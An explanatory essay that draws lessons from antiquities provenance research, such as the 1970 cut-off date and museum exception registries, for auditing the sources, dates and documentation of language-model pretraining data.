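# Auditing pretraining data: lessons from provenance research on art and antiquities

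## What provenance means for an artifact and for a training corpus

Provenance is the documented history of where a thing came from and who has held it. Museums, dealers and courts use the word for paintings, manuscripts and antiquities, and computer scientists now use it for data, including the text used to train language models. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, which can run to trillions of tokens. Developers do this training before they tune the model for use as an assistant or a coding tool. The corpus affects what the model knows, which passages it can repeat and how far anyone should trust its test scores. Yet most developers publish neither the corpus nor a full list of what went into it.

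An outsider who wants to check a training corpus's provenance faces roughly the same problem as a curator looking at a vase with no papers. Curators, dealers and lawyers have worked on that problem for decades, often badly, and a data auditor can learn as much from their mistakes as from their rules.

### An object and its papers

Cargill (2018), in *The Importance of Archaeological Provenance*, uses "provenance" for both the details of an excavated object's discovery (the dig site, the layer, the date) and its chain of custody since then. A 2015 post on the antiquities blog Looting Matters, *collecting histories and objects*, separates the two, using the example of a glass alabastron, a narrow flask for perfumed oil. The flask's find-spot, the exact place where it was dug up, is grave 172 of the Fikellura cemetery at Kameiros, on Rhodes. Its later movements between collectors, auction houses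 and museums would make up its collecting history. Some archaeologists call the find-spot the "provenience", which can be confusing. Colburn, in *Provenience vs. provenance*, reports the archaeologist Rosemary Joyce's view that the find-spot is one point within an object's longer provenance.

People want this history for different reasons, and an object's history can satisfy one and not another. One reason is title, meaning lawful ownership. Getty, the Los Angeles arts institution, recounts how the National Gallery of Art in Washington returned a drawing in 2016 to the heirs of Marianne Schmidl, a Viennese ethnologist who had sold it under duress in the 1930s, although nobody doubted that the drawing was genuine. A second reason is authenticity, since a chain of records that reaches back to the artist or the excavator is evidence against forgery. A third is knowledge of the past. Knowing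 that the flask came from Grave 172 links it to a burial and to whatever else lay in it. A similar flask with its ownership papers in order but no known find-spot may be legal to own and still teach very little about ancient Rhodes.

Getty notes that researchers can rarely establish a complete history for anything more than a hundred years old, so a ten-year gap is a reason to look harder but proves nothing by itself.

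### How a developer assembles a corpus

The find-spot of a text is where and when someone first published or collected it. Most steps between a web page and a trained model remove some of that information. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes those steps in unusual detail. Ai2 is a non-profit laboratory that releases its models together with their data.

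The work starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it reaches. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes the results in periodic batches called dumps. Ai2's team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 dumps, none later than December 2024. Each saved page carries its address and the time of the visit, which can be years after the page was written. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found substantial amounts of old text in new dumps. A crawl date therefore gives only the latest time the text could have been written, just as a dated dealer's photograph gives only the latest time an antiquity could have been dug up.

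The next step is text extraction, which removes a page's code and keeps the readable words. It usually removes links, layout, and the hidden fields where publishers record author and date. Ai2's team also removed web addresses from the text of its academic PDFs, so an article that credited its source with a link may no longer do so. A developer can store the page's address in a separate field, but the model trains only on the words.

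The team then filtered out spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent of the original set. Without a log, nobody can later tell what the filters removed or under which rule.

Removing duplicates damages provenance more than any other step. Programs first remove exact copies, which they find by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one character does. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, but the match isn't evidence of who wrote them or when.

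Two thirds of the remaining web documents were exact copies. The team then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster. If a crawler last visited a newspaper's article in 2019 and found a copy on a scraper site in 2024, this rule keeps the scraper's copy and removes the newspaper's page. The corpus then loses the record of where the article came from, just as a museum would lose the record of an artifact's origin if it kept the last dealer's invoice and destroyed the excavation notebook.

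Other teams apply the same rule. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fewer than a fifth of the pages collected around 2020 survived it. Teams can choose to keep more of the older copies, though. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, released in two versions. The version meant for searching keeps only the latest crawl of each address. The full version follows FineWeb, an open web corpus whose makers remove duplicates within each dump but not across dumps, because models trained on text deduplicated across dumps performed worse. Older copies are more likely to survive under that policy, although provenance was not the reason for it.

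Developers also add material from outside the crawl. Some license archives, which at least gives them a record of a named supplier. They also take a good deal from other people's datasets. Ai2's team took its scientific preprints from a collection called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another called RedPajama. The preprints stop in April 2023 and the encyclopedia articles in March 2023, while the web pages run to the end of 2024, so a single date for the whole corpus would mislead. Material can also go through more steps before it reaches a corpus. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web text in Ai2's previous model was the top tenth, by quality score, of a deduplicated and filtered version of a still larger pool.

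Model-written text can have several origins, and it is hard to say which of them corresponds to an artifact's find-spot. After the main run, Ai2's team trained on a further mix of 100 billion tokens, more than half of which came from sources labelled synthetic. For one of these sources, the team used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. The facts came from Reddit users, the wording from a model whose own training data OpenAI has not published, and the instructions from Ai2.

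Mixing determines how much of each source goes into training. The team sorted its web pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and drew on them unequally, repeating the best pages up to seven times. A plain list of contents would not show that the code collection, which held 137 billion tokens, contributed 409 billion to the mix, or about three passes through the same files.

Training is the last step. It slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, after each batch of text. The finished weights contain no index back to the documents. Ai2 describes even the data mixes it has released as "reconstructions" of what the training runs sampled.

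### Three kinds of claim

A developer accounts for all this by providing a manifest that lists everything in the corpus with its origin, date and processing. M denotes the manifest, and D denotes the text the model actually trained on. People make three different claims about a given item x and often confuse them.

- An inclusion claim states that x is in D.
- An exclusion claim states that x is not in D.
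- A completeness claim states that everything in D is also in M, so that the developer used nothing off the list.

Inclusion is easy to establish, since a single good piece of evidence can settle it, but a line in the manifest is not quite enough. The larger of Ai2's two models stopped its main run after 5.5 trillion tokens of a 5.93-trillion-token mix, so an item can be in the mix without that model having trained on it.

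Proving that an item was not in the training data is hard because it requires a complete list of that data. If the list is complete, the auditor only has to search it and confirm that the item is missing. If the list may be incomplete, the same search shows only that the item was not listed, and someone could have left it off deliberately. A complete list must cover every file on every machine that fed the training run, including files the auditor has never heard of.

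"Never looted" is the same sort of statement. A 1965 sale catalogue can show that a vase was in Basel that year, but not that it wasn't robbed from a tomb in 1964. Ruling that out requires an account of every step since the vase left the ground, or an excavation record like the one for grave 172, which documents the first step.

It can also be unclear what a claim to have excluded x covers. The RefinedWeb team blocked wikipedia.org from their large web corpus because they expected users to combine it with curated sources. Cheng and colleagues tested FalconRW, a model trained on RefinedWeb alone. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well the model predicted each version. It did best on versions from around January 2020. This was unexpected for a model trained without pages from wikipedia.org, but a search of RefinedWeb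 found copies of the articles from other websites. An exclusion claim therefore needs to specify whether it covers a website, an exact passage, near-copies or paraphrases, and most such claims do not.

### Where the comparison fails and where it holds

Looting a tomb leaves visible damage, but copying a website leaves it unchanged, so the owner may never notice and there may be no theft report to find. Copying also helps the auditor, because a text, unlike a vase, can be in more than one place. The original often still exists, and a developer can keep a full copy of the corpus for inspection.

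Artifacts also change less than training text does. Dealers restore vases and sometimes break them up, while developers routinely merge text from many sources and use machines to generate new text in the style of the old.

Art and training data differ most in the remedies available. The museum in Washington could return the drawing itself to Schmidl's heirs. A publisher that proves a model was trained on its articles cannot get them back out of the weights. The developer can delete the files, pay the publisher, or train a new model without the articles, but none of these is restitution in the museum's sense. Checks before training are therefore worth much more than checks afterwards. The difference is smaller in the art trade, where a late discovery can still lead to the object's return.

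The behavior of the people involved carries over from the art trade to the data trade. Sellers of art know more than buyers, and developers often know more about their training data than the public or an auditor does. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups against 24 disclosure requirements about pretraining. The average entry met 8.9 of them. Where developers released the weights but little of the data or code behind them, the average was 5.2. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and their proportions, but later Llama reports did not. Islam and Zaman note that an unmet requirement means insufficient disclosure and does not prove concealment. Still, they mostly covered models with a technical report, so disclosure across the wider field may well be worse.

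The party acquiring material can also know more than the party supplying it. *Memory Without Origin*, an essay on libraries and archives that receive requests for training material, describes institutions negotiating with less information than the AI companies. An archive knows its own papers but lacks the company's knowledge of how they will be used.

Records are also easy to invent. A forger with some old letterhead can make up a previous Swiss owner for a statue, and a dataset's manifest is a text file that anyone can falsify. Buyers also gain by not asking where things came from. The museum gets the statue, while the developer gets the tokens sooner and has fewer records for a plaintiff to find. Museum associations adopted the 1970 standard, which sets a cut-off date for an antiquity's papers, to weaken that incentive, and lawmakers have begun to require disclosure about training data.

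### Borrowing from archivists

Archivists, like art dealers, have habits worth borrowing. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, proposed that machine-learning researchers learn from archivists about consent, inclusivity, power, transparency and ethics. Their advice on transparency is the most relevant to audits. They recommended recording what the collectors added and excluded, and having several people review those decisions. Their test case was WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which held 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI had not documented which Reddit forums it drew on or when it collected the pages. Jo and Gebru conceded that archival methods take time and money at this scale, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep data to themselves. Six years later, those seem to be the main reasons so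 few developers have followed the advice.

Their five headings omit provenance itself, which is odd, because archivists have organized their work around it since the nineteenth century. Archivists mean something broader by it than the art trade does. They keep all the records of one creator together, in the order the creator left them, because a letter makes most sense beside the other letters in its file. *Kindred Contexts* (2024) finds a similar concern with context in archaeology, and some confusion in both fields about where context ends and provenance begins. A pretraining pipeline breaks the archivists' rule by design, since it separates each website's pages and re-sorts them by topic and quality.

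Archivists have also moved away from the idea that a record has a single creator. The fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its history includes the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on bark he adopted, the family that preserved it, and the editors who published it two centuries later. The Reddit quiz questions in Ai2's mix similarly have many contributors. Much work on AI data has narrower aims. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, want to trace authenticity and verify consent, which in practice tends to mean finding a rights holder. That helps in a copyright dispute but is less useful for explaining why a model behaves as it does, because the rights holder may have had no part in the filtering, rewriting or repetition that shaped the text.

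*New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026) summarizes work by Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh, who traces archival ideas in the forms AI researchers use to document datasets and asks what archives could learn in return. Northeastern University's *Data Ark* project aims to use methods from art history and museum cataloguing to set standards for describing and citing training datasets.

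The most practical thing an auditor can take from the archivists is their habit of describing a body of records as a whole before describing any sheet in it. Ai2's team had 9.7 billion web pages left after removing duplicates. Nobody can research the history of that many pages one at a time, but people can research a few dozen sources and record each one's supplier, its date and what the developer did to it.

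## Choosing a cut-off date and knowing what it proves

After dividing a corpus into a few dozen sources, an auditor needs to decide what counts as an acceptable history for each. Museums chose a cut-off date. *The meaning of 1970 for the acquisition of archaeological objects* (Gerstenblith, 2013) describes the 1970 standard, under which documents should show that an antiquity was outside its country of origin before 1970 or left legally afterwards. The rule is crude but easy to apply. AI researchers use dates similarly when they treat web text from before ChatGPT as human writing, or rely on a developer's stated knowledge cut-off for a model.

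### How 1970 became the museums' test

The 1970 cut-off comes from a convention against the illicit trade in cultural property, which UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted on 17 November that year. Museums took decades to turn it into a buying rule. Penn Museum's *Penn Declaration at 50* (2020) recounts how the Philadelphia museum announced in 1970 that it would stop buying antiquities without evidence of legal export, and how the press ridiculed it. The American Association of Museums had already discouraged the acquisition of looted objects in 1925, but Archaeology Magazine (1973) still described Chicago's Field Museum as one of the few in the country with such standards. Not everyone chose the same date. The Archaeological Institute of America's *AIA Policy on the Presentation and Publication of Undocumented Antiquities* uses 30 December 1973.

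Most museums kept buying as before. Looting Matters (2009) examined when five American museums had acquired the hundred or more objects they later returned to Italy. Only 14 percent were acquired in the 1970s, and more than 85 percent in the following two decades. These are only the cases that came to light, so they reveal little about museum buying overall, but they do show that the convention alone didn't stop the purchases.

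In 2004 the Association of Art Museum Directors (AAMD), a North American body, adopted a rolling rule that let a museum acquire a work with an incomplete history if the work had been out of its country of origin for ten years. This rewarded waiting, because an object looted and taken abroad in 2004 would qualify in 2014. ArtsJournal, an arts news site, compared the rule to thieves letting hot merchandise cool off before they sell it.

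In June 2008, AAMD switched to a fixed cut-off date of 17 November 1970. The American Alliance of Museums' *Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* recommended the same date a month later.

### What the date is for

A dealer can't get around a fixed cut-off date by waiting, because an object dug up last year will never have left its country before 1970. If museums refuse such objects, dealers will probably pay looters less for them. The effect depends on how many other buyers also refuse them and on how hard it is to fake the papers.

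The date does not show that anyone acquired the object legally. Anonymous Swiss Collector's *Profoundly Ethical*, a post on a blog about the antiquities trade, gives two examples of stolen objects that were abroad long before 1970. Thieves took a relief of a Persian guard from Persepolis in 1936, and it spent about sixty years in a Canadian museum. When a dealer brought it into the United States for sale, American authorities seized it because Iranian law had made such objects state property before the theft. The Cleveland Museum of Art bought a Roman portrait head in 2012 and later returned it because thieves had taken it from Naples in the 1940s.

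The date also does not show that an object is genuine. A fake Greek vase that a forger sold in 1920 may have excellent ownership records.

The blog calls AAMD's rule "terrible advice" and argues that the real cut-off for any object is the date of the relevant law in the country it came from. The blog is right about the law. Museum magazine's *Of Law and Ethics* (2020) likewise warns museums that a history reaching back before 1970 doesn't fully protect them from claims. But AAMD's *Guidelines on the Acquisition of Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* (2013) present 1970 as a threshold for closer research and separately require members to obey the law, so a museum that follows the whole document has to meet both requirements. The criticism applies better to museums that check only the date.

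Others thought the rule too strict. ArtsJournal reported that Philippe de Montebello, then director of the Metropolitan Museum, had argued that "orphaned objects", those with incomplete histories, should not be forever off-limits to American museums. The argument is strongest for a single object that is already out of the ground. Refusing it won't restore the lost grave, and a museum would at least put it where scholars and claimants could see it. The argument is weaker as a general policy, because dealers learn from every purchase that objects without papers still sell.

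### Exceptions, and how a loan can supply a history

AAMD's 2008 rules still allowed a museum to acquire a work with gaps in its record if the museum could make an "informed judgment" from the surrounding facts, such as exhibitions, publications and time on public display. The museum had to post the work and its reasons on a public registry, which later let researchers examine how good that evidence was. The 2013 revision added exceptions for plans that predated the 2008 rules, including gifts that a donor had already promised in writing and gifts of works that were already on long-term loan to the museum.

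The treatment of loans creates a loophole. Suppose a collector owns a statue with no record before 1995. In 1998 the collector lends it to a respected museum, which displays it publicly for seventeen years and includes it in a catalogue. If the collector gives the statue to that museum in 2015, the pre-2008 loan is enough to bring the gift within an exception. A different museum could count the display and the catalogue among the surrounding facts. All of this evidence may be true, but none of it covers the years between 1970 and 1995.

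Long display does give a claimant a better chance of noticing an object, which is presumably why AAMD counts it. Penn Museum had seen the risk by 1978, when it reserved the right to refuse loans that conflicted with the convention.

Datasets gain respectability in the same way. Once a popular collection includes a batch of text, later developers can name that collection as their source, as Ai2's team did for its scientific preprints. The collection's release date shows that the text existed by then, but not who wrote it or how the first collector got it.

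### A bell exported in 1969

A known cut-off also lets sellers work out which date they need. Albertson's *When Provenance, Policy, and Limited Museum Due Diligence Rings Old (Alarm) Bells* describes a bronze temple bell that a carillon museum in Asten, the Netherlands, bought from an Antwerp dealer in 2004. According to the information supplied with the bell, it was dug up in Battambang, Cambodia, went to Thailand in 1969, and reached Italy in 2000 and Belgium in 2003. By this account, the bell left Cambodia a year before the convention.

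The museum had asked a foundation for money, and the foundation was uneasy and referred the case to the Dutch museums' ethics committee. The committee admitted that a date as close to 1970 as 1969 might raise doubts, but it found no reason to question the dealer's account and approved the purchase. One member dissented and wanted to ask the Cambodian government, because everything the buyer knew came from one side.

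The researcher Jos van Beurden returned to the case in 2005. In later conversations, the dealer had reportedly described 1969 as only "most probable". Van Beurden also questioned the claim that the export had needed no permission. Decrees of 1900 and 1925 had made Cambodian antiquities state property and required authorization to export them, so the export might have been unlawful even if it did take place in 1969.

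The dealer Douglas Latchford gave a similar bell to the Denver Art Museum in 2005. He had written in a 2003 email of a recent find of such bells in Battambang. The museum gave up the bell in 2021 after American prosecutors filed for its forfeiture. As Albertson notes, that does not show that the Asten bell is illicit, and nobody has proved the 1969 date false. The committee's mistake was to let an undocumented date settle the matter when it was so conveniently close to the cut-off. That date should have prompted more checking than a claim of 1930 would have.

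### Text from before the chatbots

For training data, the closest equivalent to the 1970 cut-off is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Text from before then is largely free of chatbot writing. An auditor may want such text as a baseline, or may want to know how much of a corpus earlier models generated.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text was near zero before 2022 and had reached about 24 percent by August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. On the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, the final share was 27.5 percent, compared with 11.6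 percent on the most connected sites. Each snapshot mixes new pages with old ones, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher.

The near-zero figure for the early years is partly an assumption. Visokay and colleagues used the pre-2022 crawls to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human writing, which works only if those crawls contained little AI text. The better reason to trust old text is that few people then had the tools to generate text automatically. But spammers had long used machine translation and templates, and GPT-2 had been around since 2019, so it is safer to describe old text as "largely free of chatbot writing" than as "human-written".

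An author's own statement about AI use is a poor substitute for a date. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged none of the articles from January 2022 in its sample and 11.3 percent of those from March 2025. Only 3.1 percent of the flagged articles disclosed AI use in writing.

### Knowledge cut-offs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cut-off for each model, but they seldom mean it as an exclusion claim covering everything that appeared later, though people often treat it as one. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for its Claude models. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" is the date the data ends. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were January and July 2025, so anyone who treated the first date as the end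 of the data could have been wrong about six months of text.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has at least three candidate cut-off dates. It was released in September 2026, and its stated knowledge cut-off is 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions datasets from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Read strictly, that wording sets no limit on when the rest of the data was collected.

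The third date comes from testing. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in each month, and had models answer them without a search tool. They then fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy. It stays at a high level until month S, falls in a straight line, and reaches a low level in month B. For a month t between the two,

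accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S).

For GPT-6 Astra, B was June 2026, and it barely changed when the team resampled the questions. Since B is the first month at the low level, the model still had some information about May, which is after its stated cut-off. The evidence against the stated date is weaker for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its stated date is 16 February and its B was June, but the resampled estimates ran from March to June, and a B of March would be consistent with OpenAI's date.

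A model cannot be relied on to report its own cut-off date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cut-off as September 2021, but its scores dropped at September 2023, and OpenAI's stated date was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may reflect separate phases of training, though the smaller amount of web text about recent events than about older ones may also contribute.

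These tests can show that a model has information about events after its stated cut-off, but they are much weaker evidence that its training data contained no later text. A model can train on a document and still fail a question about it. Some developers also tune models to refuse questions about recent events, and those refusals look the same as a lack of information.

Even a separate, accurate date for each source, such as a manifest entry reading "Wikipedia, March 2023", can give the wrong idea of what a model learned. Cheng and colleagues define a source's effective cut-off as the date of the version that the model predicts best. RedPajama included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the full collection were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. A model trained on the collection best predicted versions from mid-2019.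 For models trained on the Pile, an older open corpus, the effective cut-off did match the date of the Wikipedia copy, March 2020, partly because the Pile's makers had deliberately repeated that copy three times. When researchers removed the duplicates and trained again, the effective cut-off moved earlier.

An auditor who needs a firm limit can use the model's release date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Weights unchanged since release cannot contain later text. An auditor can easily confirm that the weights are unchanged when the developer has published them. With a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the auditor has to trust that the developer hasn't updated it, and instructions or search tools added later can still supply new facts.

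### Dating a single web page

The date printed on a web page is often wrong for at least some of the text. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. Of the 38,879 pages they fetched, a third contained later information. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch from December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The searches covered news topics, where site owners update pages often, and a language model judged the results, so a third is not a good estimate for the web as a whole.

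Suppose an auditor finds a similar page about NATO in a corpus and wants to know whether the text predates ChatGPT. The page has three dates, one of which comes from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves dated copies of web pages.

| Date | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated on the page: 10 June 2020 | The site claims this date | Whether any of the text existed then |
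| First archived: 2 February 2022 | The text in the archived copy existed by this day | How much older it is, and what the site added later |
| Crawled for the corpus: 15 May 2024 | The text in the corpus copy existed by this day | When anyone wrote each passage |

The auditor should compare the archived copy with the corpus copy passage by passage. Let w be the day someone wrote a passage, a the date of the earliest independent copy that contains it, and e the date of the latest event that it reports as having happened. Then

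e ≤ w ≤ a.

Most passages are the same in both copies. For these, a is 2 February 2022, so they predate ChatGPT. The corpus copy also has a new paragraph on Finland's accession in April 2023. Its author must have written it between April 2023 and 15 May 2024, and may well have used a chatbot. If the auditor had applied the first-archived date to the whole page, they would have wrongly dated this paragraph to before ChatGPT too.

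The conclusion here does not depend on the stated date. That date might be correct, and it would be a reason to look for an older copy, but the site's owner can change it at any time. If the Internet Archive had first saved the page in 2023, the auditor should have recorded the text as undated, not as AI-written.

The crawl date also shows that this copy cannot have entered any training set before 15 May 2024, although an earlier copy could have.

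If duplicate removal left only the latest copy of a page in the corpus, the auditor can search older Common Crawl dumps, which are still public, for the same passages.

### Fitting the date to the question

An auditor should write down the question before choosing a date, and then specify what must have happened by that date. If the concern is chatbot writing, the text must have been written by then. A cut-off at the end of 2021 gives a safer margin than November 2022 but excludes another eleven months of material. If the question is whether a model could have known the outcome of an event, the relevant date is when its weights stopped changing, with the release date as the firm limit. For leaked test questions, the auditor needs the date when the benchmark's makers released it. Permission depends on the law, licence or website terms in force when the developer collected each source, so a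 single date is rarely enough for a whole corpus, just as the 1970 cut-off was not enough to establish whether the bell had left Cambodia legally.

The cut-off date should be fixed, because a rule that admitted any text more than two years old would have begun accepting chatbot writing at the end of 2024.

Once a cut-off date is published, suppliers know what date to claim, so the evidence should be something they could not have produced afterwards. Data auditors are better off than museums here, because a supplier who changes the date on a page today still can't add that page to a Common Crawl dump that other people downloaded in 2021. A dated copy held by someone with no stake in the sale should count for far more than the supplier's own records. Items that only just meet the cut-off need extra checks, perhaps a second independent copy for anything dated within a year of it.

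The cut-off will need exceptions, because much good text has no early copy. The auditor should define them in advance and publish each use with the reason. No event after the cut-off should count towards an exception, including a text's appearance in a widely used dataset.

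## Grading the evidence for each source

A cut-off date works only if someone can tell whether an item meets it. AAMD's public registry of exceptions to its 1970 rule shows what evidence museums have accepted, which is a kind of openness that is rare in the art trade and even rarer in AI. AAMD's *New Acquisitions of Archaeological Material and Works of Ancient Art* explains that the registry covers ancient works that members have acquired since 4 June 2008 and that lack a complete provenance after November 1970. Museums list each object's known owners, exhibitions and publications, and name the exception they relied on.

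### Three dates for one object

In 2019 Gerstenblith published a study of 1,071 objects on the registry. For each object, she recorded the earliest date the museum stated, the earliest date with private support, and the earliest date anyone could check.

Only 235 of the objects, or 22 percent, had any date before 1970. About half, 530, had no checkable date before 2008. For 253, the earliest date was that of the acquisition. All 530 could have been dug up decades ago, but an outsider cannot confirm that any of them were dug up before the museums tightened their rule.

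Some entries contain little evidence. The Metropolitan Museum's AAMD entry for a small Egyptian head, *Fragmentary Head of a Man*, begins "Probably with Charles D. Kelekian, New York" and then places the head in Nanette Kelekian's collection from some time after 1970 until 2020. It lists no exhibitions or publications. The entry gives only a probable holder for the earlier period, which is the one that matters.

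The San Antonio Museum of Art posted an entry on AAMD's registry for a perfume bottle that a collector owned "by 2018", the year he died. The museum judged that the bottle had been abroad before 1970, partly because the collector had bought ancient objects in London in the 1960s. Those purchases are evidence of his buying habits, and they would support the same judgment equally well if he had bought the bottle in 2010.

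The Virginia Museum of Fine Arts had much better evidence for a drinking cup with an owl on it. AAMD's *Apulian Red-figure Owl Skyphos* cites a Christie's catalogue from December 2001, with the sale number, lot and page, so anyone who can find the catalogue can check the date. But that date is 31 years after the cut-off, so an auditor should record the strength of the evidence separately from whether the date meets the cut-off.

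Some documents are also better evidence than others. Gerstenblith quotes a ranking of them from Levine's *The Importance of Provenance Documentation in the Market for Ancient Art* (2009). Any such ranking should account for who produced a document as well as its type. Looting Matters' *fully provenanced overheard in new york* (2008) recounts a class visit to a New York gallery, where a customer asked whether a piece of ancient jewellery had provenance. The salesperson said its provenance was "excellent" because the piece had been published three times, and produced three of the gallery's own recent sales catalogues. The Denver Art Museum had a similar problem with several Cambodian antiquities from Latchford, the dealer who gave it the bell. According to Chasing Aphrodite, a blog about looted antiquities, their only documented history was a book that Latchford had written. Anyone can check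 that the book exists, but that doesn't confirm what Latchford wrote about the objects.

An account can also contradict itself. Atwood's *Artifacts and Fictions in Baltimore* describes a Walters Art Museum show of ancient Latin American artifacts from the collector John Bourne, who had given the museum some of them. Gerstenblith found the account of the Bourne collection inconsistent. When versions of an account conflict, it makes little sense to accept the earliest date, because at least one version is wrong. The auditor needs outside evidence before relying on any of them.

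The registry lists only exceptions, so it cannot show what share of all museum acquisitions lack papers. AAMD says that objects with incomplete modern histories are only a fraction of what its members acquire. Museums may also hold records they did not post. The figures measure how well museums documented these objects in public, and cannot show how many were looted.

### The same three dates for a corpus

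An auditor can record the same three dates for each source in a corpus. If the question is whether the text predates ChatGPT, let s be the earliest date by which the developer says all the text in the source existed. Let p be the earliest such date that an auditor can support with private records or public ones, and let c be the earliest that anyone can check. Normally

s ≤ p ≤ c,

because developers will claim any date they can support and auditors can use public evidence too. The gap between s and p rests on the developer's word. The gap between p and c rests on the auditor's, since the public cannot see what the auditor saw.

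A developer's description of its data supports only s, whether it is a model card, a blog post, a published summary or the manifest itself, and however long it is. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish describing data from giving access to it, and note that descriptions are hard to verify from a trained model alone. For example, querying a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Some forms of access are also hard to verify. A developer could offer a service that answers whether a given document was in the training data, but Shen and colleagues point out that verifying its answers requires the data, so without the data those answers are still only the developer's statements.

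Private support comes from records that an auditor may see but cannot publish, such as contracts, invoices, delivery receipts, crawler logs and internal lists of hashes. A record made at the time by another company is better evidence than a developer's recent summary of it. Logs also go out of date. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026), a paper on data sharing between organizations, describes how either side can change its database so that an accurate log points to records that no longer match it. An auditor should compare the log with the current files, ideally by recomputing the hashes.

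Public support comes from records that anyone can look up. The best is the name of a Common Crawl dump and the identifier of each page's record in it, because anyone can then fetch the original. Copies in the Internet Archive also count, as do hashes published on a known date. A hash that the developer computed in 2021 but kept private supports p, not c. Even a published hash is of limited use to outsiders who cannot get the file to compare it with.

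Cleaning complicates the comparison because the extracted training text will not have the same hash as the original record. The manifest should give the record's identifier and both hashes, and the developer should supply the extraction code so that the auditor can reproduce the training text from the original record.

For most purposes, the auditor only needs to check a random sample of pages. If an auditor checks n pages and all of them match, they can be 95 percent confident that the share of bad pages in the source is below about 3/n. For 300 pages, that limit is about 1 percent. The auditor has to choose the pages, because a developer could easily pick 300 good ones.

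### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer trains a model on five sources, and an auditor wants to know how much of the text existed before 30 November 2022. The shares count tokens as the model trained on them, so a source repeated three times counts three times. Each date is the earliest by which all of the source's text existed, according to that grade of evidence.

| Source | Share of tokens | Stated (s) | Private support (p) | Anyone can check (c) |
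|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with Common Crawl identifiers | 52% | December 2021 | December 2021 | December 2021 |
| Forum posts from a data broker | 15% | December 2019 | August 2024 | None |
| Licensed newspaper archive | 14% | June 2020 | March 2022 | None |
| Public code collection | 12% | March 2021 | March 2021 | June 2022 |
| Model-written exercises | 7% | May 2025 | May 2025 | None |

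The broker says the forum posts date from 2019 or earlier, but the only record is an invoice from August 2024. The publisher states in its contract that the newspaper's archive ends in June 2020. Because this is the publisher's own claim, the auditor relies on a delivery log from March 2022 whose hashes match the files in the corpus. The developer's logs show that it had the code by March 2021, and the collection's makers published hashes for the same files in June 2022.

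For each grade, the auditor adds up the shares of the sources whose date falls before the cut-off:

- Stated: 52 + 15 + 14 + 12 = 93 percent.
- Private support: 52 + 14 + 12 = 78 percent.
- Anyone can check: 52 + 12 = 64 percent.

The developer could announce that 93 percent of its text predates ChatGPT, and that might be true, but outsiders can check the dates of only 64 percent of the text. The dates of another 14 percent depend on a log that only the auditor has seen, and those of the other 15 percent depend on the broker's word.

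If the auditor moves the cut-off to the end of 2021 for a safer margin, the stated share stays at 93 percent. The share with private support falls to 64 percent, because the newspaper's log postdates the new cut-off, and the share that anyone can check falls to 52 percent. Claimed dates tend to fall well before the cut-off, so they are a poor guide to how much a stricter one would exclude.

An average grade for the whole corpus would hide these differences. The auditor should report the three shares and split any source whose parts have different evidence. If a fifth of the web pages had lost their identifiers, those pages would need a separate row.

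### Licence labels

Each grade applies to a single claim, so a source with excellent evidence for its date may have no evidence of permission. The largest checks of permission come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. These were fine-tuning datasets, which developers use to adjust a model after pretraining, so the error rates may not carry over to pretraining corpora.

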